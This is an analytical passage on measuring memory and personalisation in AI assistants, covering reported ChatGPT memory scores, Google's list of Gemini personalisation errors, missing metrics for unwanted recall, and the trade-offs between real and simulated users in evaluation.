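OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three measures for ChatGPT's memory: whether it carries useful facts into later chats, follows preferences and stays up to date. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the scores. Recall of facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The preference score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying up to date rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

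These gains are large, but all three measures concern whether ChatGPT uses what it knows correctly. None separately measures how often it brings up personal details the user would rather it left out, although OpenAI does count instructions like "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences. In *AlpsBench*, better recall came with worse results elsewhere, so a score for leaving out unwanted details would be useful.

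Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes several mistakes Gemini can make when it personalises answers. It may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, an error Venkatachary calls "tunnel vision". It may also treat a brother's taste in music as the user's, suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce, or recommend a steakhouse a week after the user has said they don't usually eat steak. Venkatachary gives no rates for these errors, so outsiders can't tell whether they are becoming rarer.

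Apple researchers helped to build iPrefBench, but neither Apple nor Anthropic seems to have published comparable scores for personalisation in its own assistant.

### Choosing between real and invented users

Only real users can say whether they are satisfied, but their satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether the agent did the task correctly. Someone may be pleased with a restaurant booking until they find out it is for two people instead of four. Users also can't easily share the messages and payments that a thorough test would need. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* rightly left out sensitive information to protect their privacy, so the study provides little evidence of how people react when an assistant mentions something sensitive.

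Researchers can give an invented user a hospital appointment, repeat the test 100 times and know exactly which answer is correct. They can also find errors that a real user would overlook, but they can't find out whether anyone would have wanted the result.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. For personalised tasks, volunteers could run the best few agents on their own phones. Before each task, they would write down what they wanted, including details they would mention only if asked. Afterwards, they would mark the result against their notes and separately say how satisfied they were. They would send the researchers only the marks, and repeat some of the ratings a few days later.

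The written notes would reveal errors that a satisfied user might miss, and the repeated ratings would show how stable that satisfaction was. But outsiders couldn't check the marks, and people willing to let an experimental agent into their accounts may be less worried about privacy than most users.
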